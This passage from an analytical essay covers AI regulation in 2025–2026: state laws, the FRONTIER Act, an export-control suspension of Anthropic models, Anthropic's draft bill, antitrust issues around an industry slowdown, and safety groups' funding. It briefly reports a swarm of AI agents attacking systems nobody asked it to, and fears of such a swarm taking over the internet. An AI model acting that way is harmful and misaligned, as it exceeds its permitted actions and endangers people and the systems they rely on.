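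OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done or was doing both. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI praised it for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (quoted in a letter defending state AI laws, Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Meta called the law a step in the right direction. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that state bills of this kind could unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, and trade associations whose members included large technology companies had lobbied against SB 53.

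The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to have a safety plan and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

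That month, Jack Clark of Anthropic said the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies, although Anthropic took no formal position. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz called the bill stupid. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition, reduce the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replace the $100 million test with California's revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the law and asked Congress to pass a national one.

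In both states, the companies praised the law when it contained little that could stop a model. This doesn't prove that they caused the changes. Hochul had her own reasons to want New York's law to match California's, and Wiener had learned from a veto. The link between company lobbying and amendments is much clearer for SB 1047, where Anthropic's letter asked for several of the changes that followed.

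### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government stopped the release of frontier models without a new statute. President Trump signed an executive order that month for a voluntary programme to test advanced models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to suspend foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

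The order covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, writes that Anthropic complied within hours but posted a notice that made its disagreement with the government public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone, including Americans. It also argues that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime.

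The Commerce Department's letter named the two models and required a licence for them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether export law allows this requirement, since a company that lets people use a model doesn't hand over the model itself. Two House members from each party asked the department to explain its legal authority, its technical tests and what Anthropic would have to do to get the models back (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

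The government relented in stages. *The Once and Future Fable 5* recounts that more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos while the public still had no access to Fable. The department let Anthropic restore both models on 1 July. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. It had not planned to restrict its GPT-5.6 models until the White House asked it to, according to Politico's reporting in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. On 26 June it confirmed that only a limited group of organisations vetted by the government would get the models at first. OpenAI cooperated, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term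 default", which was also Altman's position in May 2025.

Anthropic's position was more awkward because Amodei had asked for this general kind of power. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes an essay from the same month in which Amodei supported a government power "to block or deter deployment" when outside assessors judged a model's risks unacceptable. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thought Amodei presumably did not have in mind an export letter without standards, sent while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

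The episode is the closest thing so far to a test of how a pre-release licence would affect incumbents, and the incumbents lost from it. The government held back the newest models of two leading American companies, while competitors with weaker models could keep selling. RANE warned that the restrictions could help Chinese developers. At its spending rate in the following quarter, Anthropic would have spent about $2 billion on computing during the nineteen days, though much of that would have gone to other models and to research. A statutory licence with clear tests and deadlines might treat an experienced applicant better, so the episode is stronger evidence of harm from an arbitrary licence than of harm from licensing in general.

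The Trump administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress meanwhile had a bill that would give such a power a legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

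- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. They must also let an independent organisation, licensed by the government, assess their safety measures continuously.

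The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would prevent some of the improvisation that occurred in June.

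The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the heaviest duties on the companies with the most money, so it resembles the case in the two-firm model in which the incumbent pays and its rival is exempt. It favours some challengers even more because the responsible official can raise the thresholds but not lower them. A company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model could therefore escape the bill. In 2023 Altman had suggested that Congress might need to lower a compute threshold as algorithms became more efficient.

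Within a week, Trahan's office published a list of endorsements, *What They're Saying*. It quotes policy institutes and safety groups, several of which still wanted changes, but no AI developer, though that doesn't mean the developers opposed the bill. In its statement on the new bill, TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, called Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft "a constructive starting point." *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the earlier draft would have blocked states from regulating AI development generally, while the July bill blocked only three kinds of frontier safety rule.

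OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law, which included evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that these requirements depended on evaluation methods that did not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act partly has the same problem, so this is a weakness of the available science as much as of OpenAI's proposal.

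In September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of a separate set of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical of the talks and feared the result would let the industry regulate itself. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

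### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's scepticism about weak rules became harder to believe in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of the kind of mass harm already described. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic told Politico that the draft put into legal language proposals the company had been promoting since June.

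The most important difference between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act is who decides whether to block a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or to the outside evaluators' findings. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available, an omission that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

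Anthropic's draft would also place weaker controls on the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license them and require proof that they were independent of the industry. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. Critics also objected that developers could pay the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act lets developers pay their compliance auditors too, but payment matters less if somebody else decides who is qualified to do the audit.

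Both bills would override state laws on frontier safety, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would give the Commerce Department no authority to set or update standards, so stricter rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on companies' security, models that escape control and automated AI research.

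Amodei's essay supported a power to block models but asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and the court hearing in the draft is an ordinary way to provide it. Anthropic had good reason to want a hearing, having just lost two models for nineteen days without one. But the FRONTIER Act also has hearings, time limits and judicial review, and it would still let the government act within hours of an emergency. Anthropic chose the stronger protection for itself, which partly undermines the rule's purpose. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

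Anthropic retreated under criticism. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised a revision (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). His account makes it less likely that he planned this deliberately, but it doesn't change what the company's staff asked Congress for, or that a spokesperson had earlier described the draft as sensible policies that Congress should act on.

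### The bills of December 2026

The federal proposals became stricter in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast the models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

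Hashim and colleagues do not mention any developer endorsing any of the three, but they do mention that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called that week for standards to keep people in control of the future. The MONITOR Act would provide a version of what Altman requested in May 2023 and of what he called disastrous in May 2025.

### The record by law

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Company positions | Outcome |
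|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models. Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed binding rules on the models themselves. | Law since August 2024 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Detailed steps for complying with the Act | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. xAI signed one chapter. Meta refused. | Published July 2025 |
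| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, liability | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture investors opposed it. Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill. Musk supported it. | Veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI and Meta welcomed it afterwards. | Law, September 2025 |
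| New York RAISE Act | At first, developers with over $100 million in computing costs; later, much the same as California | Safety plan and incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic's Clark had doubts about the first version. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law at signing. | Law, December 2025; later amended |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Three tiers of developer above 10^26 operations | Reports, audits, licensed evaluators, emergency orders | No developer appears in Trahan's list of endorsements. Anthropic circulated a weaker draft. | Not passed; Trahan has revised it |
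| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release | No reported endorsement by a developer | Proposed December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Government evaluators and standards, liability, possible limits on capability growth | No reported endorsement by a developer | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

### Which pattern fits

Blumenthal described other industries as favoring rules in general but opposing each actual one. Of the companies, OpenAI fits that description best. It asked for a licensing agency when no bill existed, lobbied for lighter duties in Europe, opposed SB 1047 and then rejected mandatory approval before release. But it signed the European code, and it welcomed both state laws after they passed, though a company gains little by attacking a law it has to obey.

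The description fits the other companies less well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the bill could still have failed. Meta asked for little regulation and opposed a good deal of what was proposed, so its lobbying was consistent with its speeches. It changed its tone on SB 53 after the governor had signed the bill.

The developers' preference for disclosure over permits explains more of the record. They most warmly praised laws that make a company publish its safety plan and report accidents but let it decide for itself when to release a model. They objected more to bills that would let somebody else stop a release or make them pay for harm. This preference also explains why Anthropic moved towards SB 1047 after Wiener narrowed the state's power to act before any harm, and why OpenAI accepted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 only as a temporary measure.

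This preference counts against the simplest version of the moat theory. Permits protect an incumbent far more than published safety plans do, so a company trying to exclude competitors should have fought for permits when legislators were ready to write them. The developers mostly fought for lower costs, fewer lawsuits and one national rule, which is what companies in many industries want from a law they expect to pass anyway. Peltzman's observation that industries tend to resist new regulation and then help to shape it fits much of this record better than Andreessen's cartel theory does.

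Several cases break the pattern. Altman and Microsoft asked for licences in 2023, and Smith welcomed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework even though it added liability. Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have bound his own company. Amodei asked in 2026 for a government power to block models, and even Anthropic's weaker draft included one, with a court in charge. Anthropic also objected to the Senate Commerce talks, which OpenAI supported, because they might produce rules that were too weak. A company looking only for the least burdensome law would have supported the talks.

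## Are agreements among AI companies to slow down a safety measure or a cartel?

A *cartel* is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should develop its most powerful models more slowly. If the companies all agreed to do this, they would have more time to make the models safe but would also compete less, so the agreement could be a safety measure and also make them a cartel.

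### Why the incentives look alike

In the earlier example of a safety race, each company earned more by rushing, although both would have been better off if both had been careful. The members of a cartel face the same problem. If the firms in the two-firm market agree to produce only 18 units each, a firm that secretly breaks the agreement does best by producing 21. The price is then 61, so the firm that cheats earns 441 and the other earns 378.

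| What a company does | Profit in the safety race | Profit in the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the agreement while the other keeps it | 4 | 441 |
| Keeps it, as does the other | 3 | 432 |
| Breaks it, as does the other | 2 | 400 |
| Keeps it while the other breaks it | 1 | 378 |

Whether an agreement to slow down is a safety measure or a cartel, each company will want to hold back only if the others do, and will want proof that they are. A chief executive's offer to slow down on that condition would sound the same whether the motive was fear of the technology or a desire for higher profits.

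A cartel raises prices for its customers and benefits nobody outside it. An agreement among AI companies to slow down also hurts customers, who get better models later, but it protects people whom a dangerous model might have harmed. Whether the added safety is worth the delay depends on how dangerous the models are.

A joint slowdown could also save the companies money, since each spends heavily on training partly because its rivals do. But companies outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. An agreement among the leaders would therefore do little to protect their lead unless the companies behind them joined it or a law forced those companies to slow down too.

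### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic raised the idea some months earlier, in an essay on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to design its own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

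On 12 September, Amodei made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

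Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if no other company did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

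The second step raised a legal problem. Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably, but Altman said that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

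Altman and Amodei may not have disagreed much. Companies can share test methods or warn each other about accidents without agreeing on how fast to develop models, and Amodei wanted a waiver only for certain conversations. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

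### "You guys are the frontier"

David Sacks answered Amodei the same night. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) quotes him as saying "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" and telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He was right about the law, because a company that slows down by itself has made no agreement with anyone. His answer works less well as a safety policy, because if several leading companies are close together, one can slow down without slowing the others much.

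Other officials also wanted to leave the matter to the companies. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said the administration would like the private sector to run any slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Neither position addressed the possibility that antitrust law might forbid the companies from acting together.

Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Josh Hawley, who had once joined Blumenthal in proposing a licensing body, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption the companies sought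 from Congress and regulators as broad, but Amodei did not describe his that way. The difference matters because a narrow waiver might let engineers from rival companies compare test results, while a broad one could let their chief executives agree on when to release products.

Trump himself took nearly the opposite view from the officials who accused the companies of trying to shield themselves from competition. He asked why AI leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

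Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Someone who feared the technology might well want both, since an agreement could start sooner than a law. But companies forming a cartel might also want both, because the agreement would restrain the leaders and the law would restrain the followers who might otherwise overtake them.

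Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wanted to help set the pace of a race his company was winning, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to want somebody else to set the pace, but a weaker reason to think the pace is safe. Karpf also agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

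On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, and want the court to stop the alleged agreement and award treble damages (three times any loss they can prove).

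The plaintiffs argue that competition makes the companies keep improving what subscribers pay for, so subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, as Stan notes, so they could win even if every executive involved was sincere.

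The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's mention of a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. That seems unfair to him, because it is careful to ask for permission when you think a plan may need it.

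The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that anyone promised anything. An executive can agree that the whole industry should slow down without committing his own company to do it. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more than the essay does, since it points to weeks of private contact between the companies. But those contacts could have concerned safety work unrelated to the pace of development.

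News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

### Engineers and railroads

If a court found that companies had agreed to slow down, it would have to decide how strictly to judge the agreement. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a formal pause as illegal *per se* because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

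Much would depend on the agreement's design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, other developers pause work on similar models, and they all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much more if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with the same outside auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also make it easier to prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

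Safety would probably not be a good defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethical code that barred engineers from discussing their fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court did not examine whether this was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a profession could not overrule it. The justices also recognised that almost any industry could make the same argument, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts are all dangerous if badly made.

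Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the potential harm is catastrophic and would largely affect people who never bought the product. The second point doesn't distinguish AI very well, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better argument, but the 1978 decision gives companies little reason to rely on that argument.

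Companies that ask for a law are in a much safer position. In the late 1940s, railroads in the eastern United States were losing freight to trucks, and they hired a public relations firm to turn voters and officials against the truckers. The firm published much of its material under the names of citizens' groups that appeared independent. The railroads also persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. In Yandle's terms, the railroads were bootleggers who paid for Baptists and to some extent invented them.

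The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads. It held that competitors may jointly lobby for a law, even if they intend it to destroy a rival. The Court disapproved of the deception but said the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics. It made an exception for a *sham*, a campaign that pretends to seek government action but is really a direct attack on a competitor's business.

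AI companies can jointly ask Congress for a licensing regime, a compulsory slowdown or an antitrust exemption, whatever their motives. If Congress ordered developers to stop at some level of capability, obeying would not be a conspiracy, but companies that privately agreed to the same limit could be breaking the law even if they were all sincere.

A company that honestly wants the whole industry to slow down has a legal reason to lobby for a law instead of making a deal with its rivals, and so does a company that wants a cartel. Lobbying for a law is therefore weak evidence of either motive.

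The *Noerr* decision may also matter in the subscribers' case. The plaintiffs cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The companies could reply that *Noerr* protects the statement because it was a request to the government.

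### Should the companies get an exemption?

The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the antitrust request is part of a pattern. The industry has also asked for preemption of state laws and a new agency to regulate only AI. In her view, each measure would free the companies from ordinary law and the people who enforce it. She blames these requests on habits that technology companies formed under Section 230, a poor understanding of law among people trained in forecasting, and the enormous sums that immunity could be worth.

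Teachout thinks ordinary law can already do a lot to prevent a catastrophe. Investors avoid products that could bring ruinous lawsuits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop a company from selling shares if it hides serious risks. Liability made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose dangers that regulators had missed. She wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to keep their power to sue, so that companies could not escape accountability by capturing one federal agency. She also argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a cartel would weaken the pressure of liability. For example, companies could agree on a lenient safety practice that courts then accept as normal care.

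Her argument is strongest against a broad exemption combined with preemption. But liability does less to prevent the kind of disaster Amodei describes. A court can only take what a company has, so damage of many times the company's value costs it no more than damage just large enough to bankrupt it.

The companies also support some rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and regulate the pace of frontier development. Teachout would probably answer that companies can control a new regulatory regime much more easily than an old one.

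The companies' case for an agreement starts with the failure of earlier appeals. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause, but no developer did. Felstead explains that each company may think it should keep going because it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic adds that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up. The threat of lawsuits after an accident would do little to slow a company that is confident in its own safety, because it doesn't expect to be sued.

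Amodei also made his proposal in public, wanted the government to mediate if possible, and offered to let outsiders check what Anthropic was doing. Cartels usually avoid all three. Publicity makes it easier for customers and officials to object, and some did so within days, but it does not make an agreement legal.

The fear of being sued could also stop companies from cooperating in legal ways. Felstead points out that a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and state attorneys general who do not have to follow federal policy. This fear is reasonable, since the subscribers sued six days after Amodei published his essay. Still, Felstead opposes a general exemption and favours a narrow arrangement with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption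 a ruse, but they too suggest a way to organise safety talks.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists, whom it did not name, whether joint safety work needed special protection. Most took a position between the two sides. They opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan.

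Their reasons varied. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* decision and did not want agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, but preferred guidance to an exemption because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third thought developers had already shown they could not be trusted to put safety first, and wanted regulation instead. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

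Guidance would help less than these answers imply, because a Justice Department promise not to sue would not stop a state or a ChatGPT subscriber from suing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his September proposal for outside evaluators, whom Anthropic had since begun to work with.

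Steps like these raise much less of an antitrust problem than a limit on the pace of development would, because they only affect how companies check their models. A joint slowdown would still be legally risky, because the companies would be signing a voluntary accord rather than obeying a law.

### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei then did part of what Sacks had told him to do. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, until January, while it improved its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

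Anthropic needed no waiver for any of this, and no competitor had promised to do the same. The delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but how strong it is depends on how much the company lost by delaying.

The six-week delay probably has little effect on safety. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Anthropic's competitors also remained free to keep training, so by the company's own earlier argument, the delay may do more to change which company leads than to slow frontier development.

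## How independent are the safety campaigners from the companies?

To make a credible case for safety laws, company leaders need the support of campaigners and scientists who have nothing to gain. But critics say many AI safety campaigners do have something to gain, because they depend on grants from donors who invested in Anthropic, and because people keep moving between campaign groups, government and the companies.

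### Who campaigned for the bills

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means it suggested the idea and helps the legislator draft and pass it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* lists three sponsors for SB 1047. One, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the lobbying arm of the organisation that published the 2023 extinction statement, according to KQED. Another, Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a youth organisation. The third, Economic Security California, seemed more worried about corporate power than about extinction. Its director, Teri Olle, complained that a handful of companies dominated AI and wanted the public computing cluster the bill would have created.

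Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 the following year, this time with the Secure AI Project. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists civil society groups, labour organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Encode also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act. Hinton and Bengio supported both the RAISE Act and SB 1047, which Hinton called a sensible approach to legislation "with real teeth".

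Other allies joined in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an opposition that included union leaders, religious conservatives, left-wing Democrats and the populist Steve Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, objected because the ban would have undone a Texas law protecting children. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, and the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban.

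These allies wanted states to keep the power to pass laws, but they did not necessarily want a particular frontier safety law. Some did not want AI to slow down. For example, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that May asking for the technology to accelerate "responsibly". The financial ties that critics describe mostly involve the groups focused on catastrophic risk.

### Grants and Anthropic shares

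The largest funder of those groups is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) described the funder's grants to think tanks and campaigners. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a more recent grant to Redwood Research.

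| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million |
| 2019 and 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million and $42 million |
| 2022 | First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million |
| April and May 2023 | RAND, a think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity | $5.5 million and $10 million |
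| November 2025 | Redwood Research, an AI safety research group | $36 million |

Moskovitz also took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). According to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), the couple moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but their spokesman would not name the non-profit.

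Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, says it was Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. He puts the stake at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He argues that the groups that depend on this money cannot let Anthropic fail, and he singles out METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as being "on Anthropic's payroll". His figures are unconfirmed. Even if they are right, the payroll remark is an overstatement, because a donor who holds Anthropic shares is separate from the company, which can't stop the donor's grants if it dislikes an evaluation.

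The incentive he describes could still be real. If the stake is worth $7.7 billion, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation $770 million, more than twenty times the Redwood grant. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. He would then not profit personally, but the groups he funds could still receive more money if Anthropic does well.

Safety campaigners may receive much more money from AI company shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is 56 times the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year, though much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to global health and animal welfare, and the co-founders may choose causes other than AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes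 that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also said that a group like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. OpenAI apparently trusted Redwood enough to have it analyse the Hugging Face attack, although Redwood's main donor had a stake in OpenAI's closest rival.

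Anthropic is also setting up its own fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic promises in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) not to use any of those shares for lobbying or political giving. The promise doesn't cover other money, some of which the company has spent on elections, and it would still allow the fund to pay a non-profit for safety research that campaigners then cite.

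### The fellows in Congress

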